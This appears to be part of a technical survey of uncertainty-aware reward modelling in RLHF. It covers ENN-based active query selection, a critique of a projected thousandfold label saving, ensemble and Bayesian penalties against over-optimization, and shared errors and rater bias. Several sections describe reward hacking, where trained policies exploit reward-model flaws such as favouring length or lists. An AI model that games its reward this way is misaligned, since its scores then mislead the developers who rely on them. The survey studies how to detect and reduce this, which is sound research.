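The paper provides evidence that choosing queries by disagreement among heads can be useful. Unlike its predecessor, it does not report a joint log loss, so it does not show how accurate the joint predictions were or whether more accurate ones would have saved more labels.

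### Where the tenfold gain comes from

The tenfold difference between 20,000 and 200,000 labels reflects two changes. Offline RLHF keeps collecting choices between responses from the original model, while information-directed exploration collects them between responses from a model that has already improved, and uses an ENN to choose the pairs. Online RLHF makes only the first change, choosing pairs at random without an ENN, and it did much better than offline RLHF. Information-directed exploration did better still, so exploration also contributed.

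Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed, and the team had to solve this problem too before online training worked well. When the language model trains on a response, the strength of the update is the reward model's probability that the response would beat its rival, minus 0.5. A response with a probability of 0.8 gets +0.3 and its rival gets −0.3. The team added a small positive number, called an affirmative nudge, to both values. A nudge of 0.05, for example, changes them to +0.35 and −0.25. The nudge, which is unrelated to uncertainty, prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate.

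At 20,000 labels, periodic RLHF is no fairer a baseline than offline RLHF, because it doesn't update the model that writes the responses until after 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. Retraining more often would make it a stronger baseline at 20,000 labels but would take more computation.

The comparison with online RLHF comes closest to isolating the effect of exploration. The exploring algorithm's main head is a multilayer perceptron, while online RLHF's is linear, but the team found that switching to a multilayer perceptron did not help the other algorithms. The algorithms also train the language model partly on the pairs they show to raters, so selecting uncertain pairs changes the language model's training directly as well as improving the reward model. One could separate these two effects by querying raters on the uncertain pairs but training the language model on random ones.

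Liu and colleagues measured their two- to fivefold gain against online training with random pairs. This makes it a better guide to the value of active selection than a comparison with offline RLHF, although it comes from smaller models and a single task.

### The thousandfold projection

The paper's abstract also projects that exploration with one million labels would match offline RLHF with one billion. Nobody ran either experiment. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each algorithm's win rate after $n$ labels,

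$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

and extended both curves. The number $a$ is where the win rate would be 0.5, and the exponent $b$ sets how fast it approaches 1. Setting the two curves equal shows that the gain in data efficiency is proportional to $n^{\rho-1}$, where $\rho$ is the exponent for exploration divided by the exponent for offline RLHF.

A gain of 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at one million means that the gain grows 100-fold while the number of labels grows 50-fold. This requires $\rho = 1 + \ln 100/\ln 50$, or about 2.18. If the gain at 20,000 labels stays at 10, other ratios give very different projections:

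| Ratio of exponents $\rho$ | Gain at one million labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 71 |
| 1.9 | 340 |
| 2.18 | 1,000 |
| 2.5 | 3,500 |

Lowering the ratio by 13 per cent, from 2.18 to 1.9, removes two thirds of the projected gain. The paper does not report the fitted exponents or their error ranges, so readers cannot tell how strongly the data rule out 1.9.

The projection also assumes the form of the curve. The training set has 200,000 prompts with one choice each, so the projection for offline RLHF reaches 5,000 times beyond the data. The formula also makes every win rate approach 1, which is probably impossible. When the original model already gives a short correct answer to a prompt, no response can be much better. If one prompt in ten is like this, and the new model wins all the other comparisons, its average win rate is still only 0.95. Every curve levelled off in the 2024 experiment.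 If these curves level off near such a ceiling, the formula will no longer describe them, and the projected gain could be too high or too low, depending on which algorithm levels off first.

### The size of the added heads

Asghari and colleagues say that the ENN increases the number of parameters by "well under 5%". The layer widths they give imply more than that. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report on the model they cite, the 9B version has 9.24 billion parameters and an embedding of 3,584 numbers. If every head reads the whole embedding, the count is:

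| Part | Parameters in each | Total for 100 | Share of 9.24 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained heads | 4.72 million | 472 million | 5.1% |
| Prior functions | 0.98 million | 98 million | 1.1% |
| Both | 5.71 million | 571 million | 6.2% |

The stated figure could still be right if the heads share a layer or read a compressed embedding, though the paper mentions neither. The increase would also be only about 3 per cent of the language model and reward model combined, but the paper compares it with the nine billion parameters of the original model.

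The difference matters little in practice, because the heads run once per response while the backbone runs on every token (a word or part of one). For a 200-token response, 571 million extra parameters add roughly 0.03 per cent to the computation needed to score it.

This ENN is far from an epinet in parameter count. It is an ensemble with prior functions, which is practical because all its members share one backbone. An epinet with the layer sizes used for ImageNet, adapted to a single reward, would need about 0.18 million trained parameters and as many fixed ones, more than a thousand times fewer than this ENN. Dwaracherla and colleagues also used an ensemble of heads and suggested that other ENNs would offer a better balance between computation and quality. The 2026 experiment did not test this, so its results support the general idea of an ENN reward model but do not show whether an epinet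 would work as well.

### Exploration without an ensemble

Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids a separate reward model by training the language model directly on raters' choices. It treats the reward for a response as the logarithm of the ratio between the response's current probability and its probability at the start of training, multiplied by a scale factor, plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared.

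Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, estimate uncertainty from the gradient of this reward, which describes how the reward would respond to a small change in each weight. If $g$ is the difference between the gradients for two responses, the method picks the pair with the largest

$$\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g}$$

where the matrix $V$ adds up the products $gg^\top$ for all the pairs selected so far. The formula resembles the one for last-layer regression, with gradients in place of features. It measures the uncertainty of the difference directly. If two paraphrases have gradients (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and $V$ is the identity matrix, each reward alone has a variance of 1.01, but the difference has a variance of only 0.04.

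$V$ does not depend on the labels, so the method can update it after each selection within a batch, before any rater has answered, and avoid asking nearly the same question twice. Asghari and colleagues select each of their 64 pairs separately, so two similar prompts in a batch may produce two similar queries. Suppose two queries both have a choice probability of 0.1 under one function and 0.9 under another. The first answer provides 0.37 nats of information, but the second adds only 0.15. An ENN could account for this overlap by using a shared index to predict both answers jointly.

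Lin and colleagues tested three language models with two to seven billion parameters on summaries and long answers. In each round, their method chose 50 of 3,000 pairs, so it could also skip some prompts entirely. It generally produced responses with higher rewards than random selection and two earlier methods did. The researchers note that selection rules tend to perform more similarly on larger models. Their error bound applies to very wide, fully connected networks, and they argue that its conclusions extend to transformers.

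Asghari and colleagues write in their literature review that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2025) also applies active selection to DPO-style training. They put the gains in earlier work at two to five times. They could not make any method that lacks a reward model competitive with their online algorithm.

Another approach uses no uncertainty estimates and instead adds a training bonus meant to favour unexplored responses. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that earlier bonuses of this kind do not work as intended. With the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, the bonus leads to the same policies as training without it, because training can increase the bonus by adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt, which changes neither the choices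 nor the resulting policy. With other penalties, the bonus pulls the policy back towards the original model.

Their corrected bonus favours responses that the original model rarely produces, and in their experiments it generally improved on training without exploration. But rarity is only a rough substitute for uncertainty, because a string of random words is rare but certain to be bad. They avoid ensembles and similar methods because they consider them too computationally demanding for large language models. The amount of computation Gemma's added heads need suggests that this objection is weaker when all members of an ensemble share one backbone.

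### Simulated raters

Dwaracherla, Asghari, Liu and Lin and their colleagues all used simulated raters in their experiments. This is understandable, because real raters would have to judge responses that do not exist until the experiment runs, and each exploration rule would need its own paid raters. But simulating the raters also makes the problem easier in several ways.

In both DeepMind experiments, the simulator draws its choices from the Bradley–Terry formula, which is exactly what the learner assumes about raters. Real preferences may not fit any set of scores. If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no reward function can represent all three majorities. People also differ from one another and get tired, and one rater's habits can make the labels of unrelated queries correlated. An ENN trained on such labels could fit a rater's habits as if they were information about the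 reward.

The same simulator also labels the training data and judges the result. A system therefore scores higher if it learns the simulator's errors, and more efficient exploration would help it learn them sooner. The simulator in the 2024 experiment agreed with about 75 per cent of real human choices on held-out data. Some of the disagreement is unavoidable noise, but the rest consists of preferences that people do not have. Asghari and colleagues do not report this figure for their simulator. Their simulator and learner also come from the same company and split text into tokens in the same way, so the two may resemble each other more than either resembles a person.

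Liu and colleagues tested how much the choice of rater matters by replacing their reward model with GPT-4o mini, a general language model prompted to act as a judge. The results became noisier. One rival exploration method that had been ahead of ordinary online training at this model size fell behind it, and another increased its lead. SEA still needed the fewest labels.

Counting labels also leaves out how long each one takes. A rater can dismiss two paraphrases in seconds, but the pairs that an ENN ranks as most informative may be long answers that reach the same conclusion by different reasoning. If such pairs took three times as long to judge, a tenfold saving in labels would save only about threefold in paid time.

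## Optimising against an uncertain reward model

Once a developer stops collecting labels and trains the language model, or policy, against a fixed reward model, no rater corrects the responses that the reward model overrates. Training makes these responses more common because it favours high scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical pattern of over-optimization, or reward hacking, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward rises for a time and then often falls.

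Suppose one response in 1,000 has a flaw that raters would dislike but that makes the reward model score it above every response without the flaw. A system that picks the highest-scoring of 10 responses selects a flawed one about 1 per cent of the time. If it picks from 1,000, it does so 63 per cent of the time. A larger sample also contains better ordinary responses, but the system becomes less likely to pick one.

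The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The policy $\pi$ maximizes

$$E_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the original model, whose responses the reward model usually scores more reliably. But this penalty limits all changes alike, including improvements that are well supported by the reward model's training data.

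### Subtracting the uncertainty

A more selective remedy lowers the estimated reward only where the reward model is uncertain. Coste and colleagues compare three ways to combine the scores of an ensemble: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance among the members. Suppose four of five members give response A a score of 3 and the fifth gives it −2, while all five give response B 1.5:

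| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 1.5 |
| Lowest score | −2 | 1.5 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0 | 1.5 |

The mean favours A, and the two cautious rules favour B.

A developer who had an exact posterior and wanted only the highest expected reward would use the posterior mean. Exact Bayesian inference already lowers the estimate for a response that looks implausibly good, so the response with the highest mean is not, on average, worse than estimated. Caution makes sense because trained networks do not give exact posteriors, or because a very bad response does more harm than a very good one does good.

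Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious and an optimistic reward from the same expression:

$$\tilde r = \pm\beta \ln E\bigl[e^{\pm r/\beta}\bigr]$$

For a normally distributed reward with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, this equals $\mu \pm \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. The minus sign corresponds to an adversary who replaces the model's reward distribution with a worse one, subject to a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them. The result approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the lowest score as $\beta$ shrinks.

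The variance formula can be far too cautious when the scores are not normally distributed. For response A at $\beta = 0.25$, the exact expression gives −1.6, but the variance formula gives −6, which is lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula for small ensembles, although they note that a variance estimated from five members has a typical relative error of 71 per cent.

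They also propose $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$ as a principled default, with $\beta$ taken from the policy's KL penalty. They acknowledge that using one number for two purposes is a simplification, and their paper is theoretical and does not test the default. Coste and colleagues often used a KL weight of 0.01, which would set $\lambda$ to 50, but 0.5 worked best in their best-of-$n$ tests.

With the plus sign, uncertainty raises an option's value instead of lowering it. Suppose A's reward has mean 2 and variance 1, B's reward is certain to be 1.8, and $\beta = 1$. A's value is then 2.5 under the optimistic rule and 1.5 under the cautious one, while B's is 1.8 under both. An exploring policy therefore chooses A, and a cautious policy chooses B.

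A developer can use the same ENN to seek uncertain responses when collecting labels and to avoid them when training a policy for release. If the reward model overrates a response during label collection, raters' labels correct it, but training a policy against a fixed reward model leaves the error in place.

### A candidate and a reference

A cautious policy should depart from a trusted reference response only if it has good reason to think that another response is better. Suppose a candidate has an estimated reward of 2.0 and the reference 1.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The candidate leads by 0.5, but the uncertainty of that lead depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards, because its variance is $1 + 1 - 2\rho$:

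| Correlation | Standard deviation of the lead | Lead less one standard deviation | Chance that the candidate is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.50 | 100% |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | +0.18 | 94% |
| 0 | 1.41 | −0.91 | 64% |
| −1 | 2 | −1.50 | 60% |

The last column assumes normal distributions. A correlation of 0.95 is plausible if the candidate is the reference with one mistake corrected, since most of the uncertainty is about content they share. A rule that treats the rewards as independent would reject this candidate, although it is very probably better.

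Many published methods instead give each response its own lower bound, here 1.0 for the candidate and 0.5 for the reference, and choose the response with the higher bound. When the standard deviations are equal, they cancel and the candidate's lead stays at 0.5, as if the correlation were 1. This rule accepts the candidate here, but it would also accept it if the rewards were uncorrelated and the switch far riskier. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, counts a preference as confident only if the intervals around the two rewards do not overlap. With intervals of one standard deviation, this amounts to assuming a correlation of −1.

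Separate bounds are also affected by the constant added to each member's scores, which raters' choices cannot determine. Suppose one member scores two responses 1 and 0, and another scores them 5 and 7. The lowest scores are 1 and 0, so the first member alone determines the ranking because its scores are lower overall. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reduces this problem by adding a training penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. Subtracting each member's score for the reference from its other scores removes the constant exactly.

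### Choosing the best of many responses

The same approach extends to best-of-$n$ selection, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the system returns one. With an ENN, the system scores the reference and all the candidates under one index, subtracts the reference's score from each, and repeats this for other indices. It then picks the candidate with the highest average lead less a multiple of the lead's standard deviation. Four equally likely functions show how this can change the choice:

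| Response | Scores under the four functions | Mean less one standard deviation | Lead over the reference less one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 0.5 | |
| A | 0.9, 1.1, 2.9, 3.1 | 1.0 | +0.40 |
| B | 3.1, 1.3, 3.1, 1.3 | 1.3 | −0.65 |

Separate lower bounds favour B, which scores 1.2 below the reference under the fourth function, while the joint rule favours A, which beats the reference under all four. B has the higher mean, so a developer who trusted the functions and did not mind the risk would still choose it.

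Correlation between score errors also determines how much selection inflates the winning score. If 16 responses are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score is too high by 1.77 on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.95, the average excess falls to 0.39, because the shared part of the error raises or lowers all the scores together and cannot affect the choice.

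### Two ensemble studies from 2023

Coste and colleagues followed an earlier design by Gao and colleagues, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgment. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. Each ensemble had five small reward models trained on identical data. The models differed only in the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples.

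In best-of-$n$ selection with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold score over that of the average single model by about 30 per cent with clean labels and about 75 per cent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimization, but the two cautious rules did not.

They also trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The cautious rules reduced over-optimization but needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which significantly lowered performance. This suggests that uncertainty penalties work best with a KL penalty. One reason may be that a policy can also exploit mistakes in the uncertainty penalty by finding bad responses on which the members happen to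 agree.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached less favourable conclusions on three tasks, two of which used human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary test data, the reward models for a task had nearly the same accuracy. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time on both summaries and dialogue.

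In best-of-$n$ selection of summaries, a larger reward model compared each chosen summary with an ordinary response. With the largest models, the win rate was 85.3 per cent for the average single model, 87.3 per cent for the mean of an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90 per cent for the mean of one whose members were pretrained separately. The cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only for smaller summary models, and using the lowest score generally did worse. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging varied models rather than from penalizing their disagreement.

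The two studies may differ partly because Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random. Random mistakes tend to make the members err in different ways, whereas systematic mistakes in human labels push them all towards the same errors.

Ensembles whose members share pretraining may not need a separate full network for each member. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three complete reward models with three linear heads on one shared model, and policies trained against the two ensembles reached similar gold scores. The experiment used a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model.

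### Newer penalties and Bayesian reward models

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) uses a response's unfamiliarity as a proxy for uncertainty. The method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then subtracts the network's prediction error from the reward. Exploration methods in reinforcement learning often add this kind of error to the reward as a novelty bonus.

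Their test used problems with checkable answers, so no second reward model had to judge the results. A 3-billion-parameter language model wrote 512 responses per problem, and the table gives the percentage of selected answers that were correct:

| Selection by | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BBH-Hard (varied reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
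| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |

With the reward model alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3 per cent and then fell as the number of responses increased. The penalty prevented most of this decline. On the other two tasks, the penalty did better without the reward model than with it, because the gain came from choosing typical responses and the reward model's scores made that choice worse.

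In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build uncertainty into the reward model itself. A response's reward is the sum of its non-negative features, each multiplied by a random weight. Both responses in a pair use the same draw of the weights, so their rewards are related, as they would be with a shared epistemic index. Training pushes many weights towards zero, which is meant to remove features, such as length, that merely accompany good answers.

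On a test set in which the worse answers are deliberately longer, the correlation between reward and length was 0.12 for the new reward model and 0.49 for an ordinary one. According to GPT-4.1, a policy trained with the new model won 50 per cent of comparisons with the original language model and lost 22 per cent. Two human experts judged 50 pairs, and by their judgements the policy won 51 per cent and lost 31 per cent. These comparisons do not show how a policy trained with an ordinary reward model would have done, or separate the benefit of modelling uncertainty from that of removing features.

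*RewardUQ* compares ensembles, dropout and a Bayesian linear head without training any policies. The linear head did best in most settings but not all, and in many cases the choice of starting model mattered more than the method. The linear head's formula gives the covariance between the rewards of any two responses, but the comparison uses only a standard deviation for each response.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) test the difference between two rewards directly, but for best-of-$n$ selection they use a separate lower bound for each response.

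*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) estimates an interval for each reward and gives unreliable rewards less influence on the policy's training. On three preference datasets, it reports less reward hacking than standard training.

| Work | Does it relate the rewards of different responses? |
|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | No, one combined score per response |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | No, one combined score per response |
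| Hahami and colleagues | No, one distribution per response |
| Yu and colleagues | No, one penalty per response |
| *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* | No, one interval per response |
| *RewardUQ* | The linear head could, but the tests use one interval per response |
| Liu, Lu and Sun | Yes when testing two responses, no in best-of-$n$ selection |
| Duan and colleagues | Yes, through shared random weights |

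*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a penalty that is close to a joint one. It measures the distance between a response's features and a reference vector, relative to how much the features of the original model's responses vary. In a last-layer model, the standard deviation of the difference in reward between a response and a reference has a similar form, $\sqrt{(\phi-\phi_{\mathrm{ref}})^\top\Sigma\,(\phi-\phi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$.

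No experiment described here compares a penalty on the lead with a penalty on each response under the same reward model. The case for joint uncertainty in cautious training therefore rests only on the arithmetic above.

### Errors that every function shares

Variation with the epistemic index measures disagreement among a set of functions. The functions learn from the same labels and usually from the same features, so they can all be wrong in the same way. Suppose five reward models each have errors with variance 1, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.8. Their mean has an error variance of 0.84, but the variance among the five models averages only 0.2. Adding more models would not help much, because the error variance of the mean cannot fall below 0.8. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembles reduce reward hacking, but averaging does not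 remove errors that all the models share.

Eisenstein and colleagues found five such errors in their policies. About 8 per cent of the answers in the dialogue data contained lists, compared with roughly half of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Even reward models with different pretraining scored these changes as improvements.

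Suppose raters slightly prefer longer answers, and the training data contain answers of up to 100 words. Every function learns to add about 0.01 to the reward for each word, with a standard deviation of 0.001 between functions. A cautious estimate that subtracts one standard deviation from the mean is 0.9 for 100 words and 9 for 1,000 words. The uncertainty grows with length, but the estimated reward grows ten times faster, so the penalty would have to be more than 10 standard deviations to stop the policy from writing ever longer answers.

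Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that epistemic neural networks may fail in the same way, because their predictions need not vary more as inputs move further from the training data. They did not test this. Prior functions are meant to add this variation, but they can do so only if they vary in the direction the policy moves. That requires features that distinguish, for example, a helpful list from an empty one.

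### Biased raters and divided raters

Some mistakes are in the labels themselves. *Discretizing Reward Models* gives the example of a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Several answers are equally useful, so if raters consistently prefer one, their choice reflects their interpretations or biases. A reward model still learns that preference as a difference in quality.

Suppose raters choose one correct answer over another 60 per cent of the time. After 10,000 choices, the standard error of that share is half a percentage point, and every function in a well-trained ENN predicts a probability of about 0.6. The ENN's joint predictions of further choices are then almost as good as they can be, but it is a mistake to treat those choices as a measure of quality. More labels from the same raters would make the ENN more certain without correcting that mistake.

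The same 60 per cent could also arise if three fifths of raters always prefer one answer and the rest always prefer the other. In a model with a single reward function for all raters, this disagreement is aleatoric uncertainty, so a penalty on epistemic uncertainty does not apply to it either. Some reward models predict a separate noise variance for each response, and subtracting that variance from the reward would discourage divisive answers. This may be a reasonable policy, but it does not protect against epistemic uncertainty in the reward model.

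Information about raters can help predict some of their disagreement. Liu, Lu and Sun multiply the difference between two answers' rewards by a number that depends on the rater's background. The number is large for reliable raters, near zero for those who choose almost at random, and negative for those who tend to pick the worse answer. This corrects for differences between raters, but a bias they all share still becomes part of the estimated reward.

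### Varied pretraining and fresh labels

Varied pretraining reduces the errors that reward models inherit from a common starting point, as the summary results show. However, it requires several pretraining runs, which take a lot of compute, and the five shared errors remained. A penalty on unfamiliar responses, like the one Yu and colleagues use, does not depend on disagreement between the reward functions, so it can catch some errors that they all share. It also discourages responses that are unfamiliar because they are unusually good.

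Fresh labels on the optimized policy's own responses address shared errors more directly. If every function gives a very long answer a 95 per cent chance of beating a short one, but raters choose it only 30 per cent of the time, 20 comparisons would normally reveal the mistake. Retraining would then change all the functions, and good joint predictions would help extend the correction to similar answers.

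*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists retraining the reward model as an alternative to penalising uncertain rewards. The two can also be combined, so that the penalty limits the damage from reward model errors between rounds of labelling. The online algorithms of Asghari and colleagues collect new labels throughout training.

The developer must choose some of these responses at random or for their high reward, not only for their uncertainty, because infomax would rarely select a pair on which all the functions are confidently wrong.

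New labels from the same raters cannot reveal a bias that those raters share. Detecting it requires other evidence, such as labels from raters with different backgrounds or more time to check claims, or results on tasks like the mathematics problems, where responses can be checked against a correct answer.
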